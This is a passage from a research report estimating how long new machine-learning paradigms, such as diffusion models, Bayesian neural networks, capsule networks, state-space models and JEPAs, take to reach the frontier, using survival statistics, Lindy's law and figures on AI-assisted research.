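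Almost everything else already existed. Song and Ermon used a U-Net, and so did Ho and colleagues. Researchers had developed this network to label the parts of an image. It shrinks the image in stages to take in the whole scene, then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Its output has the same shape as its input, so it suits predicting a grid of noise as large as the picture. Ho and colleagues also told the network the step number using a method from the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. The datasets came from image recognition, and by 2015 free software could compute gradients automatically and run on graphics cards. Even classifier guidance developed an idea from the 2015 paper.

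Diffusion models did not have to wait for most of what neural networks had waited for, because a diffusion model is a neural network trained by backpropagation. The six years therefore measure how long it took to change the training objective of a mature technology, which is a narrower job than building the technology.

### The four quiet years

If the missing piece was a simpler loss, part of the reason nobody found it before 2020 is that diffusion's main rival was doing well. GANs, introduced in 2014, were producing sharper images every year, while the 2015 diffusion model produced blobs and had to run its network many times for each image. A researcher choosing a topic in 2016 had little reason to pick diffusion. According to Quanta, the method lay dormant until two graduate students, Yang Song at Stanford and Jonathan Ho at Berkeley, made it work.

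The metrics of the time also made it hard to see what diffusion could do. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reported log-likelihoods in 2015, and FID, a measure of image quality, did not exist until 2017. The simplified loss makes log-likelihood slightly worse, so a researcher tuning a diffusion model for log-likelihood would have had reason to reject it, even though it was the change that mattered most.

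The network had to improve as well. In the ablation, a recipe like that of 2015 reached an FID of 23.69 on the 2020 network, slightly better than Song and Ermon's result, so a better network alone would have made diffusion respectable. Nobody could have built that network in 2015, because several of its parts, including the step encoding taken from the Transformer and a newer way of keeping signals at a steady size between layers, date from 2017 and 2018.

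A well-informed team could probably have reached the 2020 result by 2018 or 2019. This is a guess, but if it is right, neglect explains one or two of the six years, and computing power is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, at least for small images. Researchers put up with running the model a thousand times per image once the pictures were good.

### The same idea applied to words

Text needs a different noise process from images because words, unlike pixel values, can't be changed by small amounts. One option is to corrupt a sentence by replacing some of its tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had already done something similar by randomly flipping digits in sequences of 20 binary digits. Researchers developed several versions for language in 2021, including D3PM. In the version now common, training hides a random share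 of the tokens, and the network learns to guess them from the rest. To write, the program starts with every token hidden, has the network guess them all at once, keeps some of the guesses and repeats the process for the remaining tokens.

The other option is to represent each token as a list of numbers and add ordinary noise to that. In his history *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, dates this approach to 2022 and says it nearly disappeared after 2023. That year, researchers found that one such model trained 64 times less efficiently than an autoregressive model, the ordinary kind, which writes one token after another. Dieleman suspects that this figure and ChatGPT's success pushed researchers towards hiding tokens, though he calls his explanation speculative. He also reports that the continuous approach revived in 2026.

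By 2025, diffusion language models were large enough to compare with ordinary ones. LLaDA, with 8 billion weights, averaged 51.1 on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5, an autoregressive model of similar size, averaged 63.3. Early that year, Inception, a company led by Stefano Ermon, who wrote the 2019 paper with Song, showed a first prototype of its Mercury model. In May, Google presented Gemini Diffusion. According to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*, it performed about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models.

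The closest comparisons of 2026 set a diffusion model against an autoregressive one of about the same size.

| Diffusion model | Autoregressive rival | Quality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLLaDA 8B, before fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 63.9 against 63.3 | not compared |
| iLLaDA 8B, after fine-tuning | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 67.1 against 77.1 | not compared |
| DiffusionGemma 26B | Gemma 4 26B | lower on all six tests | 1,107 against 303 tokens a second |

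iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA from Renmin University and ByteDance, is the nearest thing to a match. The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* gives the separate scores, and they split evenly. iLLaDA was ahead on four tests and behind on four, including both tests of code. It trained on 12 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so a 64-fold penalty probably no longer applies to models that hide tokens. But Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, and iLLaDA's developers had almost two more years of experience to draw on. They attribute the ten-point deficit after fine-tuning to the reinforcement learning that Qwen2.5 had and iLLaDA lacked.

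Google's DiffusionGemma is a cleaner test of the method because it builds on the same Gemma 4 family as its rival. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* reports that it is more than three times as fast as that rival but worse on every measure of quality. An autoregressive model runs its network once per token, so 256 tokens take 256 runs, while DiffusionGemma refines a block of 256 tokens together over several passes. Diffusion is therefore faster than its main rival for text, although it is slower than its main rival for images.

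Some 2026 results look better for diffusion. Researchers at ITMO University in St Petersburg replaced the language model in an automatic research assistant with a diffusion model and changed nothing else. The assistant finished about six times faster, and its reports scored almost the same (0.3895, compared with 0.3904 before), according to CNews' *В ИТМО научились ускорять ИИ-системы глубокого поиска в шесть раз* (2026). However, another language model awarded the scores, and both versions used the same search tools, which may have made their scores more similar.

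Inception released Mercury 3 in October 2026. The company's *Diffusion at Scale* claims that the model outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 while running four to eight times faster, and that it is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the benchmark scores are the company's own. Even if the scores hold up, they compare Mercury 3 with models that OpenAI and Anthropic built for speed and low cost, not with their strongest models. The sizes of Luna and Haiku are not public.

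### No finish date for language

None of these comparisons shows a diffusion model matching the best available language models, five years after the 2021 starting point for text. iLLaDA only tied with a small model from 2024. Diffusion models' speed has made them useful in voice assistants, search and coding tools, where a quick reply matters more than the best one. But language models compete mainly on the quality of their answers, so speed alone does not put diffusion at the frontier.

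The same paradigm can therefore have reached the frontier in one domain but not in another. A forecast has to specify both the method and the domain, and an average that included only the six years for images would overstate how quickly diffusion has advanced.

Diffusion has advanced more slowly on text than on images partly because text has no natural equivalent of a slightly noisy pixel. The strength of the competition probably matters more. On images, diffusion had to overtake GANs built by a few research groups. GANs were hard to train and left out much of the variety in their data, and diffusion improved on both. On text, it has to overtake autoregressive models, which most of the AI industry develops. These models train reliably on enormous amounts of text, and GPT-3 had already shown how well they scale when the first diffusion language models appeared in 2021. Developers have since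 spent far more on autoregressive models than on diffusion language models, and they have had years to improve the methods for fine-tuning them by reinforcement learning.

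## How to count paradigms that have not arrived

Leaving out paradigms that have not reached the frontier makes the estimated wait too short. Diffusion language models have not reached it after five years, and Gaussian processes have not after thirty. The four paradigms that did took 3 years (support vector machines), 6 (diffusion on images), 23 (reinforcement learning) and 26 (neural networks), so the mean and median are both 14.5 years. Those figures exclude Gaussian processes, which have already taken longer than any of the four.

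### Why a list of successes gives short waits

Survivorship bias is the mistake of studying only the cases that passed some filter, which here is reaching the frontier. A list of paradigms that reached the frontier leaves out methods that never will and methods that will but have not had time, so the only recent paradigms on it are the fast ones.

Suppose five paradigms started in 2016. Four will reach the frontier after 4, 8, 15 and 25 years, and one never will. A historian who looks back in 2026 finds two successes with an average wait of six years, while the median wait for all five is 15 years.

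It would also be wrong to count every unfinished case as a failure, because such a case shows only that the wait is at least as long as the time so far. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in the late 1950s. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts that by 1971 the field had largely abandoned that approach for hand-written rules. A historian counting that year would have put neural networks among the failures.

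### Bayesian neural networks, 34 years on

Bayesian neural networks have waited longest. Ordinary training picks one set of weights. A Bayesian neural network keeps a posterior over all possible sets and averages their predictions, much as the doctor averaged over two explanations of a fever. The exact average is again infeasible, so researchers draw a number S of weight sets from the posterior and average over those:

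p(y | x, data) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, wₛ)

If three sampled networks put the chance that a photograph shows a cat at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the forecast is 0.6. Their disagreement is also useful, because it shows the user that the training data did not settle the question.

The start date is 1992, when MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* showed how to put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. MacKay approximated the posterior with a bell curve around one good set of weights. Neal's 1995 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, sampled from the posterior instead. The method, now known as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, moves through the space of possible weights like a particle sliding over a landscape and spends most of its time where the posterior is high. Large networks did well on small datasets without overfitting, but Neal described averaging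 over the posterior as "computationally very demanding".

This report counts Bayesian neural networks as not yet having reached the frontier, though one could argue that they did so long ago, after 11 years. Guyon and colleagues (2004) report in *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge* that the winners of a contest with 135 complete final entries combined Bayesian neural networks with another Bayesian method. That contest was about picking out useful inputs from many useless ones, which was a respectable test but not a central one. This judgement call matters a good deal for the median.

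For most of the period, nobody could check whether the true posterior was worth having on a modern network. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) settled part of the question by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's specialised chips, using a small image network and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Each new set of weights took 70,248 passes through the training images, so drawing 870 sets took about 61 million passes, compared with 100 in Karpathy's longest rerun of the 1989 digit network.

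The Bayesian average classified 89.6% of test images correctly. A single ordinary network got 83.4%, and an ensemble, which averages 50 ordinary networks trained separately, got 88.5%. The ensemble thus came within about a point of the Bayesian average with a tiny fraction of the computation. On test images that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, such as by adding noise, the Bayesian average fell to 70.9%, level with the single network and six points behind the ensemble, which Izmailov and colleagues had not expected. This result is more troubling for anyone hoping to use Bayesian methods as a safeguard, because many people want them for unfamiliar inputs. The researchers called their method impractical for most realistic uses and meant it as a reference for methods that need less computation.

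The cheaper route is variational learning, which gives every weight a mean and a spread and trains both. If q is the resulting distribution over weights, training minimises

λ · (average loss of weights drawn from q) + KL(q ‖ prior)

The KL term measures how far q has moved from the prior, which represents beliefs about the weights before seeing any data, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Until recently, training this way either took much more compute than ordinary training or gave worse predictions. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, reduced the compute to nearly that of ordinary training. They trained GPT-2-style language models from scratch on about 50 billion tokens and compared them by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would make the next token as hard to predict (lower is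 better).

| Weights | Ordinary training | Variational training |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

The advantage did not shrink as the networks grew, which is encouraging. On ImageNet, a variational network classified 77.5% of images correctly, against 76.6% for the better of two ordinary versions, and its stated confidence was closer to its real accuracy. But the comparison was only with ordinary networks of the same design. The 773-million-weight model is the largest well-documented network trained from scratch by a Bayesian method, and GPT-3 was already more than 200 times larger in 2020. Each ImageNet prediction also averaged the outputs of 64 sampled networks, so it took 64 runs. And on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five ordinary networks beat a single variational one, by 93.6% to 92.7%, although an ensemble of five variational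 networks beat both.

Little scaling up has followed. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) improved the training method on the 125-million-weight model, but the gain was no better than larger batches of text gave for the same computation. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) still relies on the 2024 results as its evidence of large-scale success.

Researchers who prefer sampling are more hopeful. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling now takes about as long as ordinary training if each run starts from an already trained network, where it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. They cite networks with 11 million to 73 million weights and a language model with 8 billion, of which 218 million were sampled. That model was much better than its ordinary counterpart at flagging unfamiliar text (0.95 against 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect),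 and slightly worse at predicting English. Although they are arguing for sampling, they concede that practical adoption "remains limited" and list storing and compressing the samples among the open problems. *Variational Routing* (2026) instead applies Bayesian methods only to the part of a language model that decides which of its sub-networks should handle each token.

### Three younger paradigms

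**Capsule networks** date from *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), which replaced single units with small groups called capsules. Each capsule outputs a list of numbers that can be drawn as an arrow. The arrow's length represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and tilt. Each capsule predicts the outputs of the capsules above it and sends most of its signal to those that agree with its predictions, as measured by the dot product. Suppose a nose capsule predicts (1, 2) for both a face capsule and a house capsule. If the face capsule's output is (2, 3) and the house capsule's is (3, −1), the dot products are 8 and 1, so the signal goes mainly to the face. If the nose and mouth capsules predict the same face, that is good evidence that a face is present.

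The first capsule network matched the best results on MNIST and was considerably better than a convolutional network at reading heavily overlapping digits. The design started about as well as support vector machines had, but then stalled. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) found that nobody had extended it to datasets of reasonable size despite major efforts, and judged that doing so was most likely impossible. They also showed that trained capsule networks do not break each image into a tree of parts and wholes, which was the purpose of the design. Work continues on tasks that are not central tests of machine learning, such as fruit recognition. A capsule network in *Multi-Scale Fruit Capsules* (2026) recognised fruit in four image collections almost perfectly, ahead of ten ordinary networks fine-tuned from ImageNet.

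**State-space models** are rivals to the Transformer. A Transformer looks back over all the earlier tokens each time it produces a new one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. A state-space model carries a summary h of fixed size instead, and updates it with each new token x:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ

If A is the number 0.9, a token keeps 35% of its influence after ten steps and about 0.5% after fifty. In 2021, Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré of Stanford introduced S4, which uses a choice of A that preserves a long history. They reported 91% accuracy in classifying CIFAR-10 images read one pixel at a time. Mamba, which Gu and Tri Dao released in December 2023, lets the update depend on the token, so the model can keep a name and discard filler words. They reported that a version with 2.8 billion weights did as well as Transformers twice its size.

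It is debatable whether state-space models have reached the frontier. Since 2024 several companies have built hybrids that mix Mamba layers with a few Transformer layers, including AI21's Jamba and, late in 2025, IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Hybrids need less compute to run on long texts, but none of these three matched the strongest models of its day, and the Transformer layers account for part of any hybrid's performance. Most leading companies keep their designs secret, so a frontier model may already use state-space layers without outsiders knowing. On the public evidence, state-space models have not reached the frontier after five years.

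**Joint embedding predictive architectures**, or JEPAs, are Yann LeCun's alternative to language models. A generative model predicts the missing words or pixels themselves. A JEPA compresses both the visible part x and the hidden part y, and predicts only the compressed version of y:

loss = ‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖²

E and E′ are the compressing networks and P is the predictor. Compression lets the system ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. But the system could also reach zero loss by compressing everything to the same value. Designers guard against this mainly by making E′ a slowly updated copy of E, much like DQN's target network.

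The count starts with Meta's first image system in January 2023, because what LeCun set out in 2022 was only a plan. In 2025 Meta reported that V-JEPA 2, with about a billion weights, scored 77.3% on a benchmark for recognising actions in short videos. According to Transformer, a robot using it could move objects it had not seen before. LeCun has since left Meta, and his new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion. The head of another world-model start-up told Transformer that today's general world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". World models also need video of ordinary tasks, preferably filmed from the first person, which is so scarce that companies pay people to cook with cameras strapped to their foreheads. A shortage of labelled photographs held back neural networks in much the same way.

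### All the cases together

| Paradigm | Start | Finish | Years by 2026 | Result at the finish, or best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machines | 1992 | 1995 | 3 | Tied with a neural network on MNIST |
| Diffusion, for images | 2015 | 2021 | 6 | Beat the best GAN on ImageNet |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 1992 | 2015 | 23 | Beat earlier methods on 43 of 49 Atari games |
| Neural networks | 1986 | 2012 | 26 | Won the ImageNet contest |
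| Gaussian processes | 1996 | None | 30 so far | Trained on a million examples, led no central test |
| Bayesian neural networks | 1992 | None | 34 so far | 773 million weights, perplexity 12.6 against 13.0 |
| Capsule networks | 2017 | None | 9 so far | Best on MNIST, nothing beyond small datasets |
| State-space models | 2021 | None | 5 so far | 2.8 billion weights, level with Transformers twice the size |
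| JEPAs | 2023 | None | 3 so far | About a billion weights, 77.3% on a video test |

The table omits two cases from earlier sections, diffusion for text and reinforcement learning added to language models, because each is a further use of a paradigm that already has a row. Including them would count those paradigms twice.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

Medical statisticians have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Dropping them would make the disease look deadlier than it is. The Kaplan–Meier estimator keeps each patient in the count for as long as doctors observed them. For paradigms, it estimates S(t), the share still waiting after t years:

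S(t) = product, over every finish up to year t, of (1 − d/n)

Here d is the number of paradigms that finished at that point, and n is the number that had waited at least that long. An unfinished paradigm counts towards n only up to its present age.

With the four finished cases, Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks, the calculation has four steps.

| Years waited | Still waiting just before | Share that carries on | S(t) |
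|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 6 | 5 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 23 | 4 | 3/4 | 50% |
| 26 | 3 | 2/3 | 33% |

The median is the first point at which S(t) falls to one half or below, which is 23 years. Dropping the two unfinished cases gave 14.5 years, but the two figures are not quite comparable, because 14.5 is the midpoint of a gap and 23 is the start of one. Using midpoints for both gives 14.5 and 24.5, and using the first point for both gives 6 and 23. Either way, including the unfinished cases raises the median by at least ten years.

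The estimate stays at 33% after 26 years because no known paradigm has taken longer than that to reach the frontier. The method therefore cannot distinguish a forty-year wait from one that never ends, and an average wait would be meaningless for the same reason.

Adding capsule networks, state-space models and JEPAs raises the median to 26 years. The share still waiting is 89% after three years. JEPAs and state-space models are less than six years old, so they drop out before year six, when six cases remain and the share falls to 74%. It is 56% after 23 years and 37% after 26. The young cases should move the median only a little, as they do here, because a method that has waited three years gives almost no information about year 23.

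### How much the median can bear

The estimate depends more on the choice of dates than on the arithmetic. The earliest defensible starts are Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis for neural networks and Samuel's 1959 checkers program for reinforcement learning. The latest relaunches came in 2006 for neural networks, 2013 for reinforcement learning and 2019 for diffusion.

| Dates | Median, six cases | Median, nine cases |
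|---|---|---|
| As in the table of cases | 23 | 26 |
| Earliest defensible starts | 42 | 42 |
| Latest relaunches | 3 | 6 |
| Bayesian neural networks finished in 2003 | 11 | 23 |

The same history can give a lag of anywhere from 3 to 42 years, depending on the dates chosen. The rule about first working demonstrations excludes most of the extreme dates. But applying it also takes judgement, and a single judgement about how central a 2003 contest was is enough to halve the median of the six cases.

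Even if every date were right, six cases would be very few. The estimate that 50% are still waiting at year 23 has a standard error of about 20 points, so a rough 95% range is 10% to 90%. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, which they are not. Reinforcement learning and neural networks needed much the same hardware, diffusion models are neural networks, and wide Bayesian neural networks turn into Gaussian processes. The table may contain only three or four independent cases.

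The cases are not a random sample either. Capsule networks are easy to remember because Geoffrey Hinton proposed them, but dozens of methods by less famous people have been forgotten, and their absence makes the table too optimistic. On the other hand, two of the six older cases are included because they resemble Scientist AI, and both happen to be slow.

The estimator also assumes that an unfinished case has the same prospects as any other case of its age. This is doubtful for capsule networks, which most of the field has given up on, but the nine-case median stays at 26 years even if they are counted as a permanent failure. The safest conclusion is only that a typical wait is more likely to be decades than years, and that a substantial minority of paradigms take longer than 26 years or never arrive.

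### Lindy's law

Another way to forecast a wait needs no reference class at all. Lindy's law is the rule of thumb that a thing which has lasted T years can expect to last about T more. Suppose we are looking at a wait from a random moment within it, equally likely to be near the start, the middle or the end. Then the chance of waiting at least t further years, after T years so far, is

P = T / (T + t)

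Setting P to one half gives the median, t = T. Setting P to three quarters gives the lower quartile, t = T/3, by which the wait has a 25% chance of being over.

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander used Lindy's law to respond to people who think the danger from AI is remote because language models cannot lead to human-level AI. His Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates the Transformer to nine years ago and modern deep learning to sixteen. By Lindy's law, the next advance as big as the Transformer has a median wait of nine years and a 25% chance of arriving within three. An advance as big as deep learning has a median wait of sixteen years and a 25% chance of arriving within about five. Alexander answers the objection that the easy discoveries have already been made by arguing that the number of researchers has grown to compensate, so Lindy's law if anything overestimates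 the wait.

Alexander's use of the rule is reasonable because he is asking when *some* new paradigm will come, and new paradigms have kept coming. The same forecast does not apply to one named method. If there is a 25% chance of a Transformer-sized advance within three years and five candidates are equally likely to supply it, each has a 5% chance. The rule also implies that every method eventually arrives, since T/(T + t) shrinks to zero as t grows. It gives Bayesian neural networks a 25% chance of arriving within 11 more years and an even chance by 2060, and it leaves no chance that they never arrive.

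Testing the rule on finished cases is less informative than it looks. In 1996, 10 years into the wait for neural networks, the median forecast would have been 10 more years, but the wait lasted another 16. In 2006 the forecast would have been 20 more years, but the wait lasted another 6. For any wait that ends, the forecasts are too short in the first half and too long in the second, so the rule cannot fail this test on average.

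The rule can still fail at a particular age. It gives a method that has waited six years an even chance of finishing by year 12. Four cases in the table waited longer than six years and are old enough to check, and none of them finished by year 12, unless the 2003 contest counts. If each had an independent even chance, that would happen one time in 16. At 20 years the rule errs in the other direction, giving a 23% chance of finishing within six more years, when two of the four did. Both finishes depended on graphics cards and the large networks they made possible, so the waits ended because of what happened around 2012, not because of how long they had lasted.

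The rule is least accurate for new methods. One year after a first demonstration, it gives a method an even chance of reaching the frontier within another year, and none of the nine paradigms in the table did so.

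## Whether past waits still apply in 2026

The median wait of 23 to 26 years comes mostly from paradigms that started before researchers had fast graphics cards, large datasets or free machine learning software, all of which are available now. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the long waits of the past are therefore a poor guide, and his main example is the language model. The opposing argument is that the leading systems now improve so fast, and attract so much money and talent, that a new paradigm has more catching up to do than neural networks had.

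### Language models since 2018

In an online debate in 2025, Byrnes answered a writer who thought it extremely unlikely that a new paradigm could go from conception to human-level AI within seven years. Byrnes argued that almost everyone in 2018 would have called an accurate forecast of language models' next seven years absurd. In his account, the approach existed only in a paper or two in 2018, and by 2025 it had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars and 40,000 papers. The best AI systems of 2018 could not pass an eighth-grade science test, but by 2025 language models could pass doctoral qualifying exams and solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

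Byrnes concluded from this only that some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more, so he would start from roughly even odds. He would not have objected to an estimate just below 20%.

The writer replied that the length of the wait depends on where one starts and stops counting. Backpropagation took about four decades to get from its 1970 version to AlexNet. Human-level AI was the endpoint under discussion, and language models had not reached it after seven years. LeCun has reason to be optimistic about his own alternative to language models, but he said in 2024 that it would need at least a decade and probably much more.

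The example is also weak because, under the rule for start dates, language models would not count as a new paradigm. OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, was a neural network trained by backpropagation. It used the 2017 Transformer design, which relied on attention, a way of letting a network look back at the most relevant words. Researchers had introduced attention about three years earlier. The seven years therefore measure how long it took to scale up one branch of a mature paradigm, so the case is more like diffusion than neural networks.

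Byrnes also picked the most successful method of its generation. Capsule networks, which appeared in 2017, had a famous inventor and could use the same software and chips, but they never got beyond small datasets. Even a forecaster who knew in 2018 that one of the two methods would transform the industry would have had to guess which one.

Many alternatives to language models have been in development for years or decades without impressive results. Byrnes agrees that the whole path from a first obscure paper takes much longer than seven years, but he thinks the last stretch can be short. The table of past cases gives this some support, since diffusion produced poor pictures for four years and then overtook GANs within two. Bayesian neural networks have gone 34 years without reaching the frontier. A short last stretch is still possible for them, but nobody can tell from the length of the wait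 whether that stretch has begun.

### What a new method inherits

Byrnes says researchers now have computing power, software and trained people that they lacked in 2018. The main free tools for building neural networks already existed in some form then, and PyTorch reached version 1.0 that year. But researchers have since built much better tools for spreading a training run over thousands of chips, saving its progress and managing its data. A feature added to PyTorch in 2023 made some programs run up to twice as fast. Thousands of engineers have also learned to run very large training jobs.

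Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about computing power on Astral Codex Ten. Five years passed between the Transformer and ChatGPT, and by his account most of that time went into scaling up. Companies have now built the data centres, so a lab that believed in a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

How much shorter a wait would be in 2026 depends on what caused it. Neural networks mainly needed faster chips and labelled data, and reinforcement learning needed neural networks. A new method that needed the same things would already have most of them. But more computing power did not bring Gaussian processes to the frontier, because their main weakness was their fixed features.

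The writer who debated Byrnes doubted that tools designed for deep learning would help much with anything else. Byrnes pointed out that researchers already use JAX, Google's rival to PyTorch, for many calculations outside deep learning. The doubt applies less to Scientist AI, because its inference machine is a neural network and could use the same chips and software. But its Bayesian training objective would still be new, and most of companies' expertise is in ordinary language models.

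Companies can also copy each other quickly. DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics score within a few months, but o1 had already shown that the approach worked, and DeepSeek started from a strong language model of its own. A company that tries an unproven paradigm has neither advantage.

### AI systems that do AI research

Waits may also be shorter now because AI systems do some of the research. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark tracks this change by how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a person. The figure was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. Clark argues that much of an AI researcher's work consists of tasks that take a few hours.

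Anthropic and OpenAI report that AI has had large effects on their own work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main figures. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Each Anthropic engineer was adding roughly eight times as much code per day as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

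These numbers are hard to interpret, partly because more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. Productivity estimates also come from people judging their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A broader survey of technical workers gave estimates of 1.4 to 2 times. A 2025 study found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower, although the tools have improved a great deal since then.

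The effect on waits would be largest if the gains compounded, with better AI speeding up research that leads to still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this process could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is

r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research, the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both efficiency and effort have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The 6.5 comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in training efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. The remaining term, e, is the proportion by which research effort rises when the available AI improves by one point. The condition holds if e is above about 0.15, so each extra point has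 to make research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured e properly. One rough estimate takes Anthropic's fourfold gain at face value and spreads it over the 16 points separating Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8. That is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain, so the feedback was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, even on this generous figure. The estimate comes with the caveats that e is probably rising and the data are uncertain, so it does not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

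AI can speed up research a good deal, but it may not speed up every part of developing a new paradigm equally. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Suppose half the work on a new paradigm is engineering and half is finding the right idea. If AI makes only the engineering ten times faster, a ten-year project takes five and a half years. Even if the engineering took no time, the project would still take five years.

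A small group can still benefit from progress made elsewhere. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which improvements shared between organisations make research as a whole self-amplifying, even when no single organisation's research is. Researchers on a new paradigm can pay for the same coding assistants as everyone else. Developers of frontier language models can too, and they have more computing power to run the assistants and test their output.

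### A frontier that keeps moving

In 1995, support vector machines had to match a neural network that misread about 1% of handwritten digits. Digit readers were improving by a few tenths of a point over several years, so the target hardly moved. A challenger to language models has to catch something that improves every month. If both sides improve at steady rates, the time to catch up is

t = G / (c − f)

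where G is the gap, c is the challenger's yearly gain and f is the frontier's. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, is about 41 points behind the best models of 2026, and the frontier has lately gained about 15 points a year. Suppose a new paradigm has just reached GPT-4's level.

| Challenger's gain per year | Years to catch up | Points the frontier gains in the meantime |
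|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 41 |
| 20 | 8.2 | 123 |
| 16 | 41 | 615 |
| 15 or less | never | no limit |

When a challenger improves only slightly faster than the leading method, small differences in its speed make a large difference to how long it takes to catch up. It would take 41 years at 16 points a year but eight years at 20, so a forecaster who cannot distinguish those rates cannot say which wait to expect. A steady rate over four decades is not credible, but the table shows why a method can improve impressively every year and still not reach the frontier.

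The calculation also leaves out the time the new paradigm needs to reach GPT-4's level. If that takes three years, the frontier gains 45 points and the gap grows to 86. A challenger gaining 30 points a year then needs 5.7 more years to catch up, or 8.7 in total. A guardrail made by fine-tuning a frontier model avoids most of this delay because it starts from the frontier.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that a tenfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training method, adds about 15 points. At the frontier, computing power has grown four to five times a year and efficiency about three times, so effective compute has grown 12 to 15 times a year. That predicts a gain of 16 to 18 points a year, close to the observed 15. To gain 30 points a year, a challenger would have to increase its effective compute a hundredfold every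 year.

That is possible for a short time, because a new method usually starts on a small budget. Suppose a challenger at GPT-4's level has used only a hundredth of the frontier's computing power. A company that trained it with the frontier's full amount would add about 30 points in one large run and leave a gap of 11 points. This supports Alexander's point that the scaling has already been done. But a challenger can make this jump only once. After that, both sides' computing power grows at the same rate, so the challenger can catch up only by improving its efficiency faster. If its efficiency rose tenfold a year while the frontier's tripled, it would gain about 8 points a year and close the remaining gap in roughly a year and a half.

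This estimate assumes that the new paradigm gains as much capability from computing power as language models do, which nobody can know in advance. The index also consists of tests that language model developers care about, and a system built to estimate probabilities might be valuable long before it scored well on all of them.

Progress at the frontier could slow. Local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite. They add that spending on AI might eventually outgrow what the economy can support. If the frontier's gain halved to 7.5 points a year, a challenger gaining 20 points a year would catch up in 3.3 years instead of 8.2. But a shortage of computing power would slow challengers too, so catching up would probably take longer than 3.3 years.

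If AI research assistants doubled both the challenger's and the frontier's rates of progress, a challenger that would have gained 30 points a year would catch up in 1.4 years instead of 2.7. The frontier would still have gained 41 points by then, because doubling both rates shortens the wait without changing the score at which the two meet. This matters for a safer replacement, which has to arrive before its rivals become too capable to control. If that happens at a fixed level of capability, speeding up both sides equally shortens the wait and the time available by the same proportion.

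### Benefits that appear only at scale

Researchers usually test a new idea on a small model because a large one is expensive. This works only if results on small models predict results on large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) checked this for several past improvements to language models. One was the Transformer, which the paper compared with the LSTM, a recurrent network that was the standard design for text before 2017.

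Researchers trained an LSTM and a modern Transformer with different amounts of computation and measured how much each needed to reach a given accuracy at predicting text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the Transformer to reach a fairly low accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. A small test would therefore have understated the Transformer's advantage, though it would have correctly measured the gain from a newer version of gradient descent, which was about the same at every scale.

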